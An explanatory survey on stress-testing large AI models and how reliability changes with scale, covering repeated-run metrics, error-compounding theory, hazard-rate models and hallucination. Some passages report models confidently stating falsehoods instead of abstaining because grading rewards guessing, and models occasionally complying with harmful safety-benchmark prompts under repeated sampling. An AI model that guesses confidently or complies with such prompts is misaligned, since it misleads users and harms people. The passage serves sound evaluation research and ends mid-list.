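# Stress-testing large AI models, and how their reliability changes with scale

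## What reliability, robustness and scale mean

Stress-testing a large AI model means making its tasks harder, longer or more repetitive, or adding more disturbances, until it fails, and recording how it fails, how often and how badly. Researchers do this because a model's best results are a poor guide to its usual ones. Models that solve very hard problems still fail at easy ones, and a model that has just done a task correctly may fail it on a second try.

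By early August 2026, OpenAI had used its models to solve ten major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that he had not necessarily expected to see one of them, a question about Ramsey numbers, solved in his lifetime. A month earlier, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) had tested six leading models on 85 visual puzzles, many of which come down to counting the loops or regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved nine of the 85 puzzles. Newer models have not closed this gap everywhere. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a November test of visual perception that includes the later GPT-6 Astra, scores on counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%. Models also fail on some questions without pictures. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026)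 reproduces answers in which Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek advise a user to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, although the car has to be there to be washed.

Models did better on other tests. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) found that six frontier models counted objects well, and that GPT-6 Astra matched people at two-dimensional spatial reasoning. Counting can therefore be a strength or a weakness, depending on what is being counted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, calls such uneven capabilities "jagged". Users can't easily tell where a model will fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes failures as local and opaque, so a model can give a correct answer to one request and a confident, wrong one to a request that looks much the same.

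A model that passes a task once can fail it on another attempt. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gave each model eight independent attempts at each auditing task. GPT-6 Astra passed 44% of its attempts. It passed 76% of the tasks at least once and 13% all eight times, so its results were mixed on the other 63%. The same model was much more consistent in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of operating a computer. It ran 50 tasks five times each with a standard interface and got the same score every time on 48 of them.

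### Models, sampling and agents

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training on a very large body of writing sets its parameters, the numerical values that determine how it turns an input (the prompt) into an output. The model's context consists of the prompt, any earlier conversation and the model's output so far. From this context, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one token, adds it to the context and repeats the process. It usually picks partly at random, in line with the probabilities. This is called sampling, and it is the main reason two runs of the same prompt can differ. Always picking the most likely token removes most of the variation but not all of it. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), which used older and smaller models, repeated runs with this method still differed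 in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and acts over many steps with little supervision.

A toy model shows how skill at hard tasks and failure at easy ones can result from the same training. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15-puzzle, a game of sliding numbered tiles into order. On 2,996 of 3,000 random boards that were new to it, the model reproduced the exact moves of the algorithm that had generated its training data. But on a board one move from solved, it played a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

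The cause is that the training data contained almost no easy boards. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. Problems that are easy for a person can therefore be rare in training. Commercial models learn from far more varied material, and the toy model does not prove that their lapses have the same cause, but it does show that a lack of easy examples in training is enough to produce such lapses.

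### Capability and reliability

Capability is how well a model does on a task, on average or at its best. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds across repeated attempts and small changes in conditions, and how predictable and limited its failures are.

In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 difficult programming tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once, but only 9 all five times. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 36 at least once and 15 all five times. Their average scores, which include credit for partial solutions, were 67.3% and 63.7%, a difference that may be due to chance. Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest Claude for users who can run several attempts and check them, and GPT-6 Astra for users who need a single attempt to be right. The first suggestion is sound, but the second is shakier because 26.6%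 of Claude's single runs earned full credit, compared with 23.4% of GPT-6 Astra's. Once GPT-6 Astra has solved a task, however, it is more likely than Claude to solve that task again.

This ranking does not carry over to other work either. On the auditing tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69% on single attempts to 44% when all eight attempts had to succeed, a much smaller proportional drop than GPT-6 Astra's, from 44% to 13%. Reliability depends on both the model and the kind of task, so a general claim that one model is "more reliable" needs evidence from several kinds of task.

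A single score can hide a difference in reliability. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol three times on each of 25 solvable engineering problems. Astra solved all 25 at least once, and Sol solved 24. Astra also solved all 25 in every run, but Sol did so for only 16.

Safety engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car-making have long treated reliability as several properties. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied four of these properties to AI agents.

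Consistency means that a system behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Aviation regulators require it of flight-critical software. Consistency does not guarantee quality, since a model that always fails in the same way is also consistent.

Robustness means that performance holds up when the input or the surroundings change, such as when a user rephrases the request, a database returns its columns in another order, or a tool times out. It needs its own test because repeating a prompt word for word doesn't show how a model handles such changes. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, the small model Qwen-3 8B's answers to a question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed.

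Predictability means that people can tell in advance when the system is likely to fail. It depends largely on calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with 80% confidence. It is well calibrated on those questions if 80 answers are right, and overconfident by 20 points if only 60 are. A predictable model also needs higher confidence on its right answers than on its wrong ones. A model that states 60% confidence on every question and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers to check. Finally, a predictable model needs some way to act on low confidence, such as abstention (declining to answer instead of guessing).

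Bounded severity means that failures do limited harm. In an average success rate, a badly formatted date and a deleted customer database each count as one failed task, but no operator would treat them alike. The US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours concerns the worst outcomes, which an average success rate doesn't measure separately.

Rabanser and colleagues describe all four as independent of capability. That is true for models of middling accuracy but less so near the top, where high accuracy requires high consistency. A model that succeeds on 99% of attempts, with five attempts per task, must succeed all five times on at least 95% of the tasks, because its failures can affect at most 5% of them. A similar limit may explain a pattern in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which compared how often models were right on at least one paraphrase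 of a question with how often they were right on the original wording. The gap tended to widen from weak models to middling ones and narrow again for strong ones. A model that is nearly always wrong or nearly always right has little room for such a gap.

### Stress tests and benchmarks

A benchmark compares AI systems on a fixed set of tasks, and the result is usually an average score. A stress test increases one factor, such as difficulty, length, the number of repetitions or the amount of disturbance, until the model fails. It produces a breaking point or a performance curve, along with a list of failure modes, which are the distinct, recurring ways the model goes wrong.

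Stress-testing comes from accelerated testing, in which engineers run a component under harsher conditions than it will meet in service so that rare failures show up sooner. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply the method to AI, replacing heat and vibration with heavier use, corrupted or hostile inputs, and altered surroundings. They also insist that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a statement of the conditions it covers, and evidence. If the model, its tools or its instructions change, the old evidence may no longer hold.

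A model's measured reliability depends on how failure is defined. In the same runs of *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.3% with partial credit, earns full credit in 26.6% of runs, and earns full credit in all five runs on 9 tasks in 100. Measured reliability depends as much on the test conditions. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected these tasks because they were difficult for current models, so none of the three figures is an estimate for everyday programming.

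Faulty questions also limit how well benchmarks can measure rare failures. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, cites a review that found invalid questions at rates from 2% to 42% across widely used mathematics benchmarks. A test with 2% invalid questions cannot establish that a model fails 1% of the time.

High benchmark scores also do not guarantee dependable work outside the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees, including the two models at the top of its capability index. One possible reason is that real assignments leave more requirements unstated. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra can solve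 extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants, though this is his judgement and not a measurement.

### Four questions about scale

Whether reliability declines with scale depends on what is growing. The question has at least four versions, and a study that answers one may have no bearing on the others.

- Is a larger model more dependable than a smaller one on the same task? Size here means the number of parameters, or the computing power that went into training, and the two usually rise together. A clean comparison needs models that differ in little else. Comparing this year's model with last year's is not such a comparison, because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computing power at the time of use.
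- Does one model become more dependable when it reasons for longer? What grows is reasoning compute, the computing power it spends on intermediate steps before answering. Its parameters stay as they were.
- Does one model stay dependable when the task gets longer? Here the worry is that small chances of error compound over many steps.
- Does reliability hold as people use models more widely, on more kinds of task? Wider use brings in inputs that no tester tried.

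Bhatia's puzzle illustrates the last problem. A test on 3,000 random boards will almost certainly include none within 20 moves of the solution, while a billion random boards would include about 300. But people do not choose boards at random, and a nearly solved board is one of the first things a curious person would try.

The answers can also conflict. A new model may make fewer errors per step than the old one but still fail just as many assignments, because users now give it longer ones.

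### How the measure can decide the answer

Even when the question is fixed, the result can depend on the choice of measure. Suppose rewording the questions in a test lowers a small model's accuracy from 60% to 54% and a large model's from 90% to 81%. The large model loses more percentage points (9 against 6), but both models lose 10% of their original accuracy.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
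| Correct, original wording | 60% | 90% |
| Correct, new wording | 54% | 81% |
| Accuracy lost, in percentage points | 6 | 9 |
| Accuracy lost, as a share of the original | 10% | 10% |
| Error rate, before and after | 40%, 46% | 10%, 19% |
| Growth in the error rate | 15% | 90% |

In relative terms the two models are equally robust, since each loses a tenth of its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness this way, dividing accuracy under disturbance by ordinary accuracy, and would score both models 0.9. In absolute terms the large model is less robust, because it loses nine percentage points and the small model loses six. The gap is much wider when measured by growth in errors, which is 90% for the large model and 15% for the small one. But the large model still answers 81% of the reworded questions correctly, compared with 54% for the small model, so it is the better choice for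 this job.

Each measure suits a different purpose. Points lost give the number of extra failures per hundred requests, which an operator has to deal with. Growth in the error rate matters to an organisation that planned its checking around the old rate, because its checkers will now receive nearly twice as many errors. Relative decline is often the fairest way to compare models that start from very different levels, since a model that starts at 5% has at most five points to lose. However, it can hide a large rise in errors when a model starts near 100%. A fall from 99.9% to 99% is a relative loss of under 1%, but it means ten times as many errors.

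The same thing happens with real data. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared a frontier model, GLM-5.2, with a small one, Tmax-9B, on command-line tasks, allowing up to 32 attempts and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt, GLM-5.2's success rate was 17.7 points higher than Tmax-9B's, or 32.1% higher in relative terms. With 32 attempts, both gaps shrank, to 8.0 points and 9.5%. But the small model went from failing about 1.65 times as often as the large one (44.9% against 27.2%) to failing twice as often (16.0% against 8.0%). The 32-attempt figures also assume that something can pick out a successful attempt. The test had an automatic checker for that, and a user without one gets the single-attempt rate.

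## What theory predicts about errors in long tasks and large models

The worry that small errors compound over a long task can be written as a simple formula. Researchers have used it both to predict that language models will fail and to explain why they keep improving.

### The compounding law

Suppose a task has H steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, its per-step accuracy. Suppose also that p is constant, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of getting all H steps right is then p^H. For a chosen success rate s, setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so the model succeeds at that rate on tasks of length H = ln(s) / ln(p).

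| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024) applied the formula to autoregressive models, which produce one token at a time and include nearly all of today's language models. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows, however small e is. LeCun called such models "doomed" and thought that only a major redesign could fix them. He repeated the argument at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

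Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a reason for optimism in the same equation. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a minor gain on a test of single steps, yet it takes the 50% length from 69 steps to 693. Progress on short tests can even appear to slow down while the feasible length keeps doubling. Going from 8 steps to 16 requires per-step accuracy to rise from 91.7% to 95.8%, but going from 32 to 64 only requires a rise from 97.9% to 98.9%. (In both cases the error rate has to halve, so the second gain is only "small" in percentage points.)

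Both conclusions follow from the equation. LeCun holds e fixed and lets the output grow, while Sinha and colleagues let e fall and ask how much longer the task can get. The equation doesn't establish how low e can go or whether it describes real models.

### Where the assumptions fail

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions its three assumptions: independent errors, a constant error rate and no recovery from errors.

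*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption. Consider a hypothetical model that errs on 0.1% of steps in half of its tasks and on 1.9% of steps in the other half, for an average error rate of 1%. If its errors were independent at that average rate, it would finish a 690-step task about once in 1,000 attempts. Instead, it finishes about one in four, nearly all of them from the half with the lower error rate. When errors cluster in some tasks like this, assuming independence at the average error rate underestimates how often a model will finish long tasks.

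Variation in the error rate between tokens does little by itself to make long answers more reliable. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues, in reply to LeCun, that most of the risk lies in a small number of "key tokens", on which the coherence of the whole answer depends. With k key tokens among n, the chance of a correct answer becomes (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k), where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non, the rate on ordinary tokens, is much lower. If 20 of 1,000 tokens are key tokens with a 1% error rate and the rest have an error rate of 0.001%, the answer is correct 81% of the time, the same as with a uniform error rate that has the same average. If k grows in proportion to n, the chance of a correct answer still decays exponentially, so the reply only works if key tokens become rarer as answers get longer.

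The error rate may also depend on how much a model has to keep track of. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied arithmetic and other repetitive tasks with a single correct output. They propose that small errors build up in the attention mechanism, the part of the network that picks out relevant earlier tokens, and that the model gives a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, which they interpret as a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, though not all. If they are right, a model can be almost perfect on short versions of a task and still fail on long ones, even if it "understands" both equally well.

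Dropping the no-recovery assumption changes the prediction most. Miranda proposes an alternative with two states, on track and off track, and some chance r of getting back on track at each step. Over a long task, the chance of being on track settles at r / (e + r). With e = 1% and r = 10%, that is 91%, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. Without recovery, the chance would be 50% after 69 steps and 0.1% after 690. Miranda therefore thinks the useful comparison is between models with and without a verifier, such as a proof checker that rejects invalid steps and lets the model try again. This analysis only applies to errors an agent can undo, such as a bug in its code, and not to those it can't, such as a mistaken email it has already sent.

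LeCun's e is the chance that a token takes the answer out of the set of correct answers for good, so a mistake that the model notices and corrects doesn't count. If a model can correct its mistakes, e is smaller than the rate of visible mistakes. Long answers are only likely to be correct if e is very small. At e = 0.1%, a model would produce a correct answer of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. Models that solve open problems in mathematics must therefore either make errors much less often or catch them.

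Sinha and colleagues found that models err more often when their context contains their own earlier errors, a tendency called self-conditioning that makes recovery harder. This matters a lot when errors are repairable, because an unrepaired error makes the next one more likely. It would make no difference under the strict compounding law, where the first error has already ruined the task.

### Half-lives and changing hazards

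Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) avoids this problem by using survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next moment given no failure so far. Ord used data from the research organisation METR, which had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. METR measured each task's length by how long it takes a person.

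Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant for each minute of human working time. Each agent then has a half-life, T50, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T50). Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This is the compounding law with task length measured in human working time, which avoids having to define a step.

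Under this model, the task length for 80% success is always ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the length for 50% success. The length for 99% success is about 1/70 of the 50% length, and the length for 99.9% is about 1/700. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lengths were 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

The constant-hazard model fit people less well. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so the model predicts a success rate of about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks (eight half-lives). Their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the graph pooled people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern.

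In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. A reanalysis of METR's data had replaced it with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter, k, for how the hazard changes during a task. The success rate becomes 0.5^((t/T50)^k). The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises during the task if k is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. Every AI model in the data had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and the figure for people was about 0.37. Newer models had lower hazards overall, but k had barely changed.

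The table gives the success rates that each value of k implies for agents with the same 50% length.

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a tenth of the 50% length | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success at eight times the 50% length | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |
| 80% length, as a share of the 50% length | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 99% length, as a share of the 50% length | 1/69 | 1/1,160 | 1/93,000 |

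A falling hazard therefore helps on long tasks but makes near-certain success harder to achieve on short ones. With a 50% length of one hour, the 99% length is 52 seconds under a constant hazard and 3 seconds with k = 0.6. The human value of k gives an absurd 0.04 seconds, so these curves deserve little trust this far from the data.

The falling hazard in METR's data may come largely from the mix of tasks, rather than from agents becoming steadier as they work. The invented model with two kinds of task also has a falling hazard, even though no single run improves. Its average error rate starts at 1% per step, and after 69 steps the rate among runs that have not yet failed is about 0.5%, because most of the runs on hard tasks have already failed. Sinha and colleagues used one task with identical steps and found that errors became more frequent as the task went on.

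The Weibull curve is not clearly the right one either. METR's standard curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better and gives a 99% length about 20 times as long. In March 2026, METR tested several curves by leaving out groups of related tasks and predicting the results on them. The Weibull did about as well as the standard curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the choice among reasonable curves changed the 80% length by a factor of about two. Ord concludes that 99% lengths are deeply uncertain, which is a problem because much useful work needs at least that level of reliability.

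### A ceiling set by the task

All of these models leave open whether scale can keep lowering the error rate. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that on many tasks it can't, because the language model lacks enough information to determine the right output.

Majumdar measures this with entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. X is what the model can see, mainly the prompt, and Y is the right output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before X is known, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty X removes. The reliability ceiling is R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y). If eight outputs are equally likely to be right and the prompt narrows them down to two, the uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 1, so R* is 2/3.

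The proof is that a model's output depends only on what it can see (plus random sampling), and processing information can't add to it. The output therefore can't carry more information about Y than X does, however large the model is. This part of the theory needs almost no other assumptions. But R* is a share of information, so it can differ from the success rate. In the example, R* is two-thirds, but the best possible model would be right half the time.

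Majumdar splits the gap below 100% into a resolvable part and a subjective part. The resolvable part comes from missing information, such as a company's codebase or a clearer specification, and can be closed with retrieval, tools and clarifying questions. The subjective part comes from questions with no settled answer, such as which of two endings makes a better story, and nothing can close it. Arithmetic and fully specified code have no gap. This fits the suggestion that models do worse on real assignments than on benchmarks because real assignments leave more unstated.

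Step-by-step generation lowers reliability further. Majumdar assumes that every token has at least some minimum chance of introducing an intolerably large error, that errors add up, and that later tokens never undo earlier errors. Under these assumptions, the upper limit on the chance of an acceptable output shrinks exponentially with output length. This result generalizes the compounding law and also assumes no self-correction. The limit barely restricts reliability on a well-specified task if the model's chance of a serious error is close to zero.

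Errors spread faster when distant parts of the output depend more on each other. In Majumdar's account, errors in code tend to stay local, and a checker can catch a mismatched bracket soon after it appears. In a poem, an early misstep can spoil everything after it, and no checker can judge the poem from its first half. However, the supporting measurements covered stretches of only 32 tokens, too short to show how an early design mistake affects a large program.

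Theory relates scale to loss, the average error in predicting the next token, through the formula max(A / N^α, B / D^β) + H(Y|X), where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and A, B, α and β are constants. Scale can reduce the first term, but only by adding whichever of parameters or data is scarcer. It cannot reduce H(Y|X), the uncertainty that remains after seeing the prompt. The exact exponents depend on strong assumptions about how patterns in the training data are distributed, but this limit on what scale can reduce does not.

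For factual questions, the boundary between the two terms is less clear than the formula suggests. Majumdar counts missing world knowledge as absent context, but a larger model can store more facts in its parameters and so supply some of that context. Majumdar concedes that neither the ceiling nor the ties between tokens can be observed directly. The theory explains why performance on some tasks should level off below 100%, but it can't yet predict that level for a particular task.

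### Why trained models guess

Language models sometimes hallucinate, which means they confidently state plausible falsehoods instead of admitting that they don't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper traces hallucinations to two stages of a model's development.

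The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with an easier job, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones when half are of each kind. Any language model can do the sorting, by accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If it accepts a false statement, it will also sometimes produce that statement. If it rejects a true one, it has given too little probability to the truth, and most of the missing probability has to go to falsehoods. The result, in the version published in *Nature* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, is:

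error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| / |E| is the ratio of valid statements to errors, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration by comparing how often the model's output and the training text land above the threshold. This concerns the probabilities a model assigns to text, not the confidence expressed in its answers. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the sorting error rate is 10% and the other terms are negligible, the model must produce errors at least 20% of the time.

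Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell correct spellings from misspellings almost perfectly, but there is no pattern to learn for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. In an idealised setting with such facts, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. More parameters don't help with a fact missing from the training data, and even error-free data would not remove the problem.

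Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way benchmarks are graded discourages it. Most give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine graded this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

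OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model would score −4.

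The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, and abstaining scores zero, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 points for a threshold of 90%.

Kalai and colleagues tested how such scoring would affect a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, and Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61. With a stated penalty of one point, it raised every score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.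 The experiment shows that ordinary grading penalises a useful safeguard. It is plausible that ordinary grading also leads developers to make training choices that cause models to guess, but the experiment did not test this.

The theorem implies that a pretrained model will make some errors if it is well calibrated in this sense and has to deal with facts it could not learn. Not every language model must hallucinate, however. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a fixed database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would have a large δ and be useless for most purposes. The theorem does not give an error rate for finished products, which go through further training and often have access to search.

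Larger models will not necessarily be better at abstaining. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no ability in Māori can decline to answer, while a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

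## Repeating and rewording the same task

The simplest stress test is to run the same task many times, which shows how much of a model's success depends on chance.

### At least one success, or all of them

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits programming, where a programmer can run several attempts and keep whichever passes the tests. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because these agents have to handle the same request correctly every time.

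If a model succeeds on 90% of independent attempts, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or 43%. The chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − 0.1^8, or 99.999999%.

This calculation assumes the same 90% success rate on every task. If a model always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, its average, pass^8 and pass@8 are all 90%. Real results fall between these two cases. On τ-bench's retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts and had a pass^8 of 25%, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). A uniform success rate of 61% would have given a pass^8 of about 2%, so the model must have solved some tasks almost every time and failed others much more often.

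To estimate the two measures, a tester runs a task n times and counts c successes. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the formulas:

- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The formula for pass^k gives the chance that k runs drawn at random from the n recorded ones are all successes, and the formula for pass@k gives the chance that they include at least one. With six successes in eight runs and k = 2, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. Squaring the observed success rate of 75% gives 56%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average because chance variation in the observed rate raises the average of its square. The formulas only work if earlier attempts don't affect later ones. An agent that cancels an order on its first attempt leaves nothing to cancel on its second,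 so the tester has to reset the database before each attempt.

A small gap between the share of tasks a model solves at least once and the share it solves every time can mean that the model fails consistently. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its multi-stage analytical tasks. In one category of 48 tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% at least once and 31% all three times. In another category of 18 tasks, it solved none, so the gap was zero.

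Pass^k can also hide changes between versions of a model. If an update fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others, the overall score may stay the same, even though some users have lost a function they relied on. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore compares the repeated runs task by task, with a statistical test for each change.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a tester runs a model n times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the tester can rule out rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, though lower rates remain possible.

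| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures that rate would cause in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 630,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

(The 3/n approximation is poor for very small n, so the first row uses the exact formula.)

These figures are upper limits, not estimates. A model with 1,000 clean runs may never fail, but the test can't rule out 3,000 failures in a million uses. Running one prompt a thousand times gives no limit for other prompts, and running a thousand different prompts gives a limit only on the average failure rate for prompts of that kind.

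### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Safety benchmarks often run each prompt only once or a few times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) examines what they miss. The method, APST, was applied to GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, all well behind the current frontier. It used 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, with five from each of 18 risk categories, such as fraud and privacy violations.

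Broadwater first ran each prompt three times at temperature zero. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. Broadwater then ran the same prompts 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Another model, GPT-4o mini, labelled the answers, and any answer that was unsafe or incoherent counted as a failure.

With three samples per prompt, Gemma and GPT-OSS looked almost equally safe, scoring 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 samples, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%.

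However, the extra samples alone cannot explain this contrast. An average over three samples per prompt is noisier than an average over 100, but it is not biased towards safety. The benchmark gives half a point to an answer that does not clearly refuse a harmful request, and nothing to a harmful or incoherent one. Scoring the labels from the 100-sample runs this way gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Both are well below the three-sample scores, and the difference is too large to be chance. Something else must have differed between the two sets of scores, possibly the grading. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater also reports that one of the four models failed 31.9% of the time with only three samples, against 7% to 11% for the others. Three samples were enough to identify the worst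 model.

Repetition is more useful for finding individual prompts that fail occasionally. A prompt with a 10% failure rate has a 73% chance of passing all three runs in a set of three and almost no chance of passing all 100 in a set of 100. For all four models, sampling each prompt many times lowered the share of prompts with no failures. The estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, so a tester may not need 100.

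The comparison between Gemma and GPT-OSS also depends on what counts as a failure. If only harmful answers count, Gemma failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS (5.4% against 1.3%). If answers without a clear refusal count too, it failed 11 times as often (19.5% against 1.7%). Adding incoherent answers lowers the ratio to 2.5, because GPT-OSS gave them 6% of the time and Gemma never did.

GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8, while the other three models' rates changed little. A lower temperature therefore did not always make a model safer.

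### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

No developer can run three million tests for every kind of failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from tests that produce no failures. The researchers measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a bad output on any given run, rather than only recording whether it produced one. A model may refuse two harmful requests every time in a test, yet have a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying with one and a one-in-a-billion chance of complying with the other.

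Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises in a predictable way as the number of queries grows. Their method has three steps:

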